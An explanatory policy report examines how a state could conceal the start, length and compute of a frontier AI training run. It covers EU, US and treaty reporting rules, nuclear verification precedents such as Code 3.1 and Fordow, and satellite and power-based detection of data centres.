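# What a State Can Hide About a Frontier AI Training Run, and How Reporting Rules Change It

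## Training runs and the three facts a state may want to hide

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system at or near the limit of what AI can do at the time. Developers make one through a training run, in which many thousands of specialised chips work together, usually for months, to set the model's parameters. These are the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how the model responds. A state that carries out or sponsors a training run may want to hide three facts from other states: when the run begins, how long it lasts and how much computing it uses. How well it can hide them depends on how visible the hardware is and on who has a right to ask about it. A treaty or the founding rules of a project shared by several states can create such a right.

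### From chips to a finished model

Work on a model starts well before its training run. Researchers test designs and mixtures of data in smaller experiments, because a mistake in the full run is expensive. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has called such experiments essential before a long and costly run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Managers then reserve chips for the run, taking up a large block of a data centre or several data centres. A fast network joins the chips so that they can act as one machine.

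Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of a training run. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Software measures how far off the prediction was, works out which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. The chips repeat this over trillions of tokens, exchanging results with one another. Engineers save a copy of the parameters at intervals so that they can resume after a failure. A run can therefore stop and start again, which makes its length less definite.

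A pretrained model can continue a text, but it is not yet good at following instructions or working through a long problem. Reinforcement learning improves these abilities. The model attempts tasks, such as mathematical problems or programs that a computer can test, and a scoring procedure rates each attempt. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the better-rated behaviour more likely. This stage can use a lot of computing, so a count that ends with pretraining may miss much of the run. The developer then tests the model before releasing it or using it internally.

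Inference means running the finished model for users. Unlike in training, the parameters stay fixed while the model reads a request and produces an answer token by token. Separate groups of chips can handle separate requests, and the load rises and falls with demand. Training and inference use largely the same hardware. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI computing, describes data centres whose chips both train and operate frontier models. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to separate, because the model must generate its attempts before they can be scored. A building full of AI chips is therefore evidence of a capacity to train, but only weak evidence that a run is under way.

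### The arithmetic of a run

The size of a run is its compute: the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Four quantities determine it:

**compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time**

A chip's peak speed is the number of FLOP per second (FLOP/s) it could perform if it never waited. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. Chips fall short of their peak because they lose time moving data, waiting for one another and recovering from faults. Analysts measure a mix of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, puts one H100-equivalent at 1,979 trillion operations a second for 8-bit numbers. At the more precise 16-bit format, the rate is half that, about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

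Take a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40 per cent utilisation. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the cluster performs

100,000 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day.

An observer who knew the exact number of chips and dates could still misjudge the compute by a factor of two or three, because it also depends on utilisation and number format. With utilisation between 30 and 50 per cent, the daily figure is between about 2.6 and 4.3 × 10²⁴. If the developer trains in the 8-bit format at the same utilisation, the figure doubles.

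A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents draws roughly 100 megawatts (MW). This figure is based on Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimated in August that the site held 1.112 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW of IT power, the electricity available to the computers. That is 85 MW per 100,000, and cooling and other overheads bring the total to somewhat more than 100 MW. Older or less efficient chips need far more power. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power, or 210 MW per 100,000. Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) puts the cost of a 200 MW training campus at roughly $8.2 billion, so the 100 MW cluster would cost about $4 billion. Many governments could afford that, but spending it through a small ministry would attract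 notice.

### The largest runs and clusters in late 2026

The largest training run on public record produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Larger runs have very probably taken place since Grok 4, because the machines for them exist. Epoch's latest estimate is that the Colossus 2 data center had reached about 1.475 million H100-equivalents by 28 October 2026, with 1,246 MW of IT power and about 1,680 MW in total (reported in Winer, *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI*, 2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026).

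The formula shows what each of these sites could do if its owner used the whole site for a single run at 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision.

| Cluster | H100-equivalents | IT power | FLOP a day | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 100,000 | about 85 MW | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | about 146 days |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 170 MW | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | about 180 days |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | about 10 days |

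These are upper limits, since a site rarely serves one purpose. Several companies use Colossus 2, for example. Epoch AI also cautions that its figures are for capacity, which may exceed the power a site draws at any moment.

The world's largest cluster in September 2024 had 100,000 H100-equivalents. Cottier estimates that the record has doubled every seven months since that summer. In late 2026, a number of companies and more than one state can assemble a cluster of that size, which is now mid-sized. Far fewer can carry out the very largest runs. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

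Runs have also become longer. Across 38 leading language models released after 2020, Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. It expects growth to stop near nine months, around 2027, because chips and methods improve so fast that a developer who started later with better ones would overtake a longer run. In nine months, the 100,000-chip cluster would perform a little over 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But the nine-month limit is economic, so a state that valued secrecy more than efficiency might accept a longer run on fewer chips.

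### Why a rival wants to know

Knowing when a run starts gives other states warning time. Suppose a government starts a Grok 4-sized run on the 100,000-chip cluster on 1 January. Pretraining and reinforcement learning would end in late May. A rival that learns of the run in its first week has almost five months to negotiate, protest or speed up its own work, while one that learns of it on 1 April has eight weeks. Developers unintentionally give some further notice because, as Epoch AI observes, they do the research computing for a model several months before releasing it, but a government that wants a model for its own use need not wait for a release.

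A rival that knows when a training run started and how long it will last can predict when the new model will be ready for testing. It can then plan for that month instead of guarding against surprise all year. The prediction can still be wrong, because developers can finish a run early by adding chips partway through.

The amount of compute used in training is a rough guide to what a model will be able to do. More compute has generally produced more capable models, which is why several laws use it to decide which models carry extra duties. But Transformer reported that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, and evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller competitors such as GPT-5. Better methods also produce more capable models from the same compute. Epoch AI's study of run length put algorithmic progress at about threefold a year, with a range from two to six,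 so 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used well in late 2026 may be equivalent to about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. A rival that learned only the compute would know the model's broad capability range but little about how capable it is within that range.

Anyone who can estimate the number of chips from a site's power supply and learns when the run began and ended can use the formula to work out the compute to within a small factor. A state that wants to hide the compute of a run at a visible site therefore has to hide how long the run lasted or how much of the site it used.

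### Companies, national projects and multinational projects

In late 2026, companies build the leading models, and many parties hold records of their work. SpaceX owns the chips at Colossus 2, but Anthropic and the software company Cursor also use them. When SpaceX registered its shares for sale, it disclosed that the site's first cluster had about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and about 210 MW of computing power. Epoch AI then used these figures to check its reading of the satellite images. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, approved an agreement for more than 100 MW of the site's electricity supply, Winer reports. Some developers mainly rent their chips from other companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and in those cases both the developer and the chip owner hold records. All these parties keep records because they have investors, customers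 and suppliers, not to inform foreign governments.

A national project is a frontier AI project that one government directs, whether its own employees or contractors do the work. The government can classify the contracts and decide what every supplier may disclose. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence. It tentatively argues that merging would leave fewer people outside the project with both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice, and would make the project and the government less independent of each other. The note allows that a single project could have strong checks and transparency rules, but these would depend on policy, which is easier to reverse than competition. The argument concerns misconduct at home more than hiding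 runs from other countries, though much the same people would be in a position to notice either.

A multinational project is one that several governments fund and oversee under shared rules. No such project exists at the frontier of AI, but the idea has circulated for some years. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) mentions a version in which states hand certain kinds of advanced development to a joint body and outlaw them elsewhere. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed his own design.

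A government that runs a project alone controls all the records of its training runs, but when several governments share a project, each holds some of the records, so none of them can easily hide a run's start, length or compute from the others.

That claim rests on reasoning about how a shared project would have to work, since there is no case to observe. It also applies only to the project's members. A government outside the project might learn no more about it than about a national project, and any member with enough chips at home could carry out a parallel run there that the project's own reports would not cover.

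### What verification means

Arms-control negotiators faced the same difficulty with missiles and nuclear material, and their answer was verification, the process by which each party checks that the others are complying. Each state formally declares what it has and where, and inspectors and analysts check these declarations against other evidence. Wasil and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear material, routinely uses satellite images to evaluate states' reports and plan inspections. The hardest part is finding what a state did not declare, because even a perfect inspection of a declared site reveals little about a hidden one. For AI, Wasil and colleagues distinguish between a forbidden training run, which may take place inside a known data centre, and a forbidden data centre. They want reliable warning of either before the violator has gained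 a meaningful advantage. Even an imperfect search has some value, since a state that expects to be discovered may decide not to cheat.

Compute is easier to monitor than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy. Chips are physical objects that occupy buildings and draw power, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a compute-based scheme that computer scientists are now discussing. A developer would notify its host government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing would confirm the notice before giving access to the chips. The scheme depends on the developer, the supplier and the government being separate parties. In a national project, one government may direct both the developer and the supplier, leaving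 no independent party to confirm its notice to the world.

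## Deciding when a run must be declared

A rule that requires developers to give notice of a training run must specify which event triggers the notice. There are at least five options: the decision to train, the reservation of chips, the first training step, the moment the run passes a compute threshold, and the end of the run. Earlier events give other states more warning, but they leave poorer records and a government can more easily deny or disguise them.

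### Five events that could trigger notice

A state may decide to train a model months before the run starts. A declaration at that point would give the planned start, length and compute, and rivals would have the whole preparation period to respond. But the decision is often just a signature on a document that the government holds, so officials can describe the project as a study until the week training begins. Plans also change, so a state that gave false figures could later claim to have revised them.

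Reserving chips leaves firmer evidence, because a developer that rents its chips signs a contract and the supplier keeps a copy. But a government that owns its cluster may never need to reserve anything, and it can also set chips aside for inference and switch them to training later. A notice at this point shows other states how many chips are available, and therefore the most compute the run could use per day, but not when the run will start or how long it will last.

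Training software records the time of the first step to the nearest second, so a genuine log shows exactly when a run began. But the log gives other states no advance warning, and they may disagree with the developer about which step was the first. A state could call the first month of training a preliminary experiment, save the parameters and continue training from them under another name.

Lawmakers like compute thresholds partly because they spare small developers the paperwork. Runs below the threshold do not have to be declared, so a state can avoid reporting by keeping a run just under it, or by dividing the work among several models and merging them afterwards. Unless the rule also requires dates, a notice does not show when the run began or when it will end.

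The developer knows a run's true length and compute only when the run ends. A notice filed then can therefore report both accurately, but it gives warning only of the model's coming use, not of the run itself. A state can also delay this notice by describing any further reinforcement learning as part of the same run.

### What counts as the start

Suppose a developer pretrains a model in January, applies reinforcement learning in April and releases it in June. In September it trains the same parameters for two more months on new data. A lawyer could defend either January or September as the start of the work that produced the autumn version. If the developer had built the January model on parameters from the year before, the start of that earlier training would be a third possible date.

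The most detailed official treatment of this problem is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They interpret the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, which presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with the "large pre-training run", the main run on a large body of data that builds the model's general abilities, though smaller experiments may come first. Anything the same developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release, counts as part of the same model.

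On this reading, the September training does not count as a new run. The model already passed 10²⁵ FLOP in January, so the developer would apparently not have to give notice again. That suits a regulator that mainly wants the developer to keep assessing the model's risks throughout its life, but it is much less useful to a rival government, for which two months of extra training on a large cluster may matter as much as the original run.

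A different rule applies when someone other than the original developer does the further training. The European Commission regards the new developer as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model the size of Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that threshold is 1.7 × 10²⁶. A state that took over such a model could train it on the reference cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents for about 49 days before reaching the threshold. If the new developer doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a systemic-risk model drops to a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, which the same cluster would pass in about a day.

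When a model passes a threshold also depends on which compute is counted. As a general rule, the Commission counts all compute that contributes to the model's abilities: pretraining, fine-tuning, and the generation of private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards. If a model reuses parameters from an earlier model, the compute used to train them counts too. Developers may leave out safety tests, failed experiments, exploratory research that only taught the staff something, and reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

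The most important omission is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger "parent". The parent's compute does not count towards the smaller model's total. The parent has its own total if the developer also sells it, but if the developer keeps it purely for research, the larger run may never appear in any notice. A treaty that copied this list would need a separate duty to declare parents.

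Two technical choices affect how much a declared figure reveals. The guidelines count every operation equally whatever the number format, so a run in the 8-bit format reaches a threshold in half the time. They also accept estimates accurate to within 30 per cent, so a declared 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP could stand for anything between 3.5 and 6.5 × 10²⁶. On the reference cluster, that is a margin of 44 days in either direction, so even an honest compute figure leaves the run's length quite uncertain.

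A rule meant to warn other states could define the start of a run more strictly, as the first change to the parameters of any model whose total compute, including compute inherited from earlier models, is due to exceed the threshold. Experiments would not count if the developer discarded their parameters. If the developer kept them, the start date would move back to the experiment's first step. The rule could also treat every later stage above a fixed size, say 10²⁶ FLOP, as a new run with its own start date, so the September training would count.

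### How fast a cluster passes a threshold

At 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, the formula for compute gives the following times from the first step.

| Threshold (FLOP) | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 4 minutes | 25 seconds |
| 10²³ | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁵ | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 29 days | 3 days |
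| 10²⁷ | 290 days | 29 days |

A run that began on the reference cluster on 1 January would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on 3 January and 10²⁶ on 30 January. It would end in late May, still short of 10²⁷, so a treaty whose only threshold was 10²⁷ would not cover a run the size of Grok 4.

Deadlines add to the delay. If notice is due two weeks after the run passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the reference cluster will have done about 6 × 10²⁵ by then, or 12 per cent of the run. The larger cluster will have done 4.9 × 10²⁶. It would finish a Grok 4-sized run in just under 15 days, so the notice would arrive as the run ended. Colossus 2 could do 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two weeks if its owner devoted the whole site to one run. A two-week deadline no longer gives any warning of a run on the largest clusters, though it looked prompt when the fastest had 100,000 H100-equivalents. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring notice before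 training starts, or by stating the deadline as an amount of compute instead of a number of days.

### What existing laws require

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a duty to declare a run. A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once its model passes 10²⁵ FLOP or once it knows that the model will. The Commission reasons that developers allocate their chips well before training, so they should estimate the total compute before the large pretraining run begins. In effect, the deadline runs from the planning stage. But a developer that completed its estimate just before the run could still argue that it had two weeks to notify, which is almost as long as the whole run on the larger cluster.

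The notice must contain the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and describe how the developer estimated it. The guidelines list no dates. The description may still reveal something about the run's length, because one of the two suggested methods starts from the number of chips and the time they run. The other method, for large language models of a common type, multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. A developer that did not want to reveal the length of its run could use that method. The Act does require developers to record training time in their technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request. Other governments have no such right. The Commission publishes a list of systemic-risk models, but it must protect trade secrets in doing so.

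The exemptions matter more to a state than to a company. Article 52 binds only those who place a model on the EU market. Public authorities and developers outside the Union can be providers, but a government that trains a model for its own use does not place it on the market. The Act also leaves national security to the member states, excludes AI systems that serve only military, defence or national-security purposes, and excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. That last exclusion is hard to reconcile with a duty to give notice before training. The European Commission appears to resolve the conflict by expecting notice only from those who intend to sell the model they train. It would usually hold the coordinator responsible for a model that a consortium develops, which offers a starting point for assigning responsibility in a project shared by several states.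 The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

The United States had a broader rule for fifteen months. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about ongoing or planned training of models above 10²⁶ operations. No publicly known model had reached that size at the time. Companies also had to report the location and total power of any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit format or 50,000 in 8-bit. The order therefore covered clusters as well as runs, and a cluster stays in one place long enough for someone to check it. The reporting duty applied to companies and other private organisations, so a laboratory that the government ran itself had nothing to report.

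In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to implement the order. It would have required companies to report every quarter on any run above 10²⁶ operations that they were carrying out or planned to begin within six months. A company that decided on a run just after one filing could have trained for three months before having to report it, long enough for the reference cluster to do 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The department never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

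Two states have since passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law therefore applies once such a run starts, but the developer need not report the start. It must publish certain facts about the model on release and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send that office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. Such a summary might reveal that an unreleased model exists. The law lets developers redact their published documents for national security reasons, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

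New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but not to declare a run's start, length or compute. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 exempted universities engaged in academic research. Congress could override both state laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI legislation, describes a White House proposal to do so, which had not been enacted as of July.

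The White House has relied on voluntary commitments instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: controls that monitor a model during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The reports go to the board. Mascellino mentions no obligation to tell the government that a run has begun, and the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Its text refers only vaguely to future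 laws.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a separate, voluntary framework for federal review of frontier AI systems. The framework may go further, but the administration has kept it confidential. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), policy advocates urged Trump in September to publish it. While it stays secret, foreign governments cannot know whether companies report their runs under it and cannot rely on it for information.

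| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What triggers a report | Start | Length | Compute | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | In force | Passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or knowing that the model will | No | Only in documents the AI Office can request | Yes | European Commission |
| US Order 14110 | Revoked | Ongoing or planned training above 10²⁶ | Not specified | Not specified | Capacity of large clusters | Federal government |
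| Commerce proposal | Never final | Training above 10²⁶, under way or planned within six months | Roughly | No | Only that it exceeds 10²⁶ | Commerce Department |
| California SB 53 | In force | Release, safety incidents, internal risk assessments | No | No | No | The public and a state office |
| New York RAISE Act | Due in January 2027 | Mainly safety incidents | No | No | No | The public and a state office |
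| White House Accord | Voluntary | None for a run | No | No | No | Company boards |

These measures are all domestic or, in the EU's case, regional. Even a perfect report under any of them would go to one authority, which would have no duty to share it with a rival state.

### Thresholds in treaty proposals

Proposals for international agreements set thresholds anywhere from 10²² to 10²⁷ FLOP, a 100,000-fold range. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Four specify no threshold because they address how to verify an agreement rather than what it should forbid. Among the others, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthony Aguirre, and separately Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence above 10²⁵ FLOP and ban runs above 10²⁷. A run the size of Grok 4 would be illegal under the first plan and would need a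 licence under the other two.

The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. It would ban new training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The researchers set these thresholds low because nobody knows how large a run would have to be to produce dangerous abilities. The ban would have covered many models that were near the frontier in 2025. Some were only slightly above the threshold, such as DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese laboratory, which the researchers estimate used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

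A frontier-scale cluster passes 10²² FLOP within minutes, so notice given only after a run crosses that threshold would be of little use. Scher and colleagues would therefore require approval beforehand and also control the hardware. Any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips at 40 per cent utilisation would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. The limit on chips therefore achieves most of what the limit on runs is meant to achieve, and it does not depend on anyone's account of when a run began.

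Miotti and Aguirre also propose limits on processing speed. Koopmanschap and Barten list figures between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s, roughly the peak 16-bit speed of 100 to 100,000 H100s. Four of the eight proposals require an authority's approval before training. Applying for approval declares the run early, and a state that trains without applying breaks the agreement as soon as training starts, however small the run turns out to be.

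Negotiators would have to lower the compute threshold regularly to keep covering the same abilities, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, perhaps threefold each year. A lower threshold covers more developers and smaller sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to make hidden capacity the hardest part of any agreement to police.

### Code 3.1 and the Fordow plant

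Nuclear inspectors have fought over a similar question for decades. States that accept full safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also agree on technical arrangements with it, including a clause called Code 3.1 that sets the deadline for submitting the design of a new facility. In the original 1976 version, the deadline was normally 180 days before the facility was due to first receive nuclear material. A state could therefore lawfully build an entire enrichment plant without telling anyone, as long as it reported the plant six months before use.

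After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret Iraqi weapons programme, and in 1992 the IAEA's governing board adopted a modified Code 3.1, which requires states to submit design information as soon as they decide to build a facility or authorise its construction. For a training run, the equivalent change would move the reporting trigger from around the first training step back to around the decision to train.

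The difference mattered in Iran's case. In 2002 an opposition group exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, which was still under construction. Iran replied that the original code had not yet required it to declare the plant. It accepted the modified version in February 2003, then announced in March 2007 that it was returning to the original. The IAEA answered that neither party could change the arrangement alone.

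In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France, who already knew about the plant from their intelligence services, publicly denounced it. Iran said that it had made the decision to build Fordow in the second half of 2007, after returning to the old code, and that the plant would not operate until 2011. By that account, it had reported early. The IAEA held that the modified code still applied and that Iran had broken it. The agency also had information from several sources that design work had begun in 2006, when Iran still accepted the modified code.

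Fordow began enriching uranium in December 2011. Under the original code, notice would have been due in the middle of that year. Under the modified code, it was due in 2007 at the latest, at least three and a half years earlier. The extra warning depended on a date in the Iranian government's files, and inspectors could check that date only indirectly, through satellite images and foreign intelligence.

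The same weakness would be more severe in any AI rule based on the decision to train, because a training run involves less visible construction than a plant inside a mountain. It would help to tie the earliest notice to a physical event, such as the start of building work on a data centre above a certain size or the delivery of its chips. A treaty should also say what happens if one party renounces the reporting rule. Iran agreed to apply the modified code again under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped in February 2021.

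### Notices of launches and exercises

Some military agreements set much shorter deadlines. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and area of impact. The rule has no size threshold. A false notice would be pointless because the other side can see the launch for itself, which it cannot do with a training run.

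Military exercises are a closer parallel, because they vary in size and a government can describe them in more than one way. The Vienna Document, which covers Europe and parts of Asia, requires states to give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops and to invite observers to those with more than 13,000. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their exercise Zapad, but several Western governments believed the true number was far higher. The document also waives advance notice when commanders call an exercise without warning their own troops. An AI agreement that excused urgent or unplanned runs would create the same loophole.

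### Combining several notices

Negotiators could require several notices instead of choosing a single event. The first would be due when work on a large site begins, the second 60 days before a planned run, and the third within a day of the first training step. Updates would follow at every further 10²⁶ FLOP, with a final notice when the run ends. For the run that starts on 1 January, the 60-day notice would be due on 2 November and the first three updates on 30 January, 28 February and 29 March.

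The updates would make the other notices harder to falsify. A state that had declared 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40 per cent utilisation should send one about every 29 days. If they came every 20 days, the cluster would be larger or more efficient than the state had declared. If they came every 40 days, some of the chips might be doing something else, and auditors would know which weeks of the site's records to examine first.

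## What outsiders can see without the state's cooperation

A rival that the state won't let in to audit a site's records can use national technical means, which are ways of watching another state without its cooperation, such as satellites and signals intelligence, along with public permits, sales records and informants. With these sources, outsiders can usually find a data centre big enough for a frontier run and estimate its power capacity to within a factor of about two. They have much more trouble working out what the chips inside are doing, and no published method would reliably reveal the day a run began.

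### Finding large data centres

Heat makes a large data centre hard to hide. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which the operator has to release outside the building. A 100 MW site therefore needs long rows of cooling equipment, either chillers or cooling towers with fans several feet wide. It also needs a substation to bring in power and, usually, dozens of backup generators. Anyone can buy satellite images sharp enough to show this equipment, for between a few hundred and several thousand dollars each.

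In November 2025 Epoch AI launched the Frontier Data Centers Hub, a public database built on such images. Its analysts find candidate sites through announcements, permits and earlier research. They then measure the cooling equipment in satellite and aerial images, work out how much heat it could remove and infer the site's total power. They check the results against permits and company statements. At launch the database covered 13 sites in the United States with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15 per cent of all that chipmakers had delivered. The analysts were studying big, mostly already publicised projects in an open country, so that share does not show how many sites satellites can detect. Nobody has published a comparable search of a country that was trying to hide its data centres.

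Outsiders can also see new capacity coming long before it is ready. Sites in Epoch AI's database took between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1,000 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* followed a project in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, from bare ground. Images from May 2024 showed two construction yards, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the frame was still nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", but an inspector could use images in the same way to test a government's declaration about a building site.

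xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its original Colossus data centre in Memphis, but photographs from a specially commissioned flight showed 35 there by April 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. A foreign government could close its airspace to such a flight, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that a satellite could also have captured the turbines.

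In both cases, the location was already known. According to the study, satellite images are poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because a large hall can look like any other industrial building. Some of Amazon's designs show no clear cooling equipment, and getting a usable image may take a long time in cloudy regions.

### How small a site can escape notice

Smaller data centres look more like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their main evidence is a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller sites, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

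Four missed sites are too few to establish the size below which the classifier fails. The sample had no site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection might begin to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't say how many sites above 10 MW the classifier found or how often it mistook other buildings for data centres. If a national search covered a million sizeable buildings and the classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have a thousand false alarms to investigate.

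A better reason to expect a limit near 10 MW is that cooling equipment changes at about that size. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A 10 MW data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres, so towers beside it look unusual for a building of its size, whereas smaller data centres use the same cooling equipment as neighbouring buildings.

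| H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | Large cooling plant, substation, rows of generators | 3 days |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a small building | 29 days |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 290 days |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years |

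A 10,000-chip site, which satellites might miss, would need four years to match the compute used to train Grok 4, so it is too small for a frontier run on its own. It could still break a treaty with a low threshold, because it would pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a month. These times assume 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision. States that depend on less efficient chips would find a site harder to hide, because it would need more power for the same compute. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia needs about two and a half times as much power per H100-equivalent as Colossus 2.

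Electricity records can help find sites that look ordinary from above. An office uses far less power at night, while a data centre draws a high and nearly constant load. So do smelters, paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has counted 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A 10 MW load is therefore only a reason to look at a site more closely. An analyst also needs the power company's help, which a foreign state can block, and a site with its own power plant may never appear in the company's records.

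Other methods work mainly once a site is under suspicion. Signals intelligence reveals little because the chips in a training run exchange their results over a network inside the building. Ground sensors can pick up the vibration of cooling machinery, even from an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby. Informants and building permits can reveal a site whatever the building looks like, and Western intelligence services knew about Fordow before Iran declared it. But these sources offer less on a small site, which employs few people and produces few documents.

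All these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers cannot rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. The top of the range matters most to a rival, because a cluster of 100,000 is big enough for a run the size of Grok 4. They relied on open research and acknowledge that they examined concealment only briefly. Intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites.

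### Accounting for the chips

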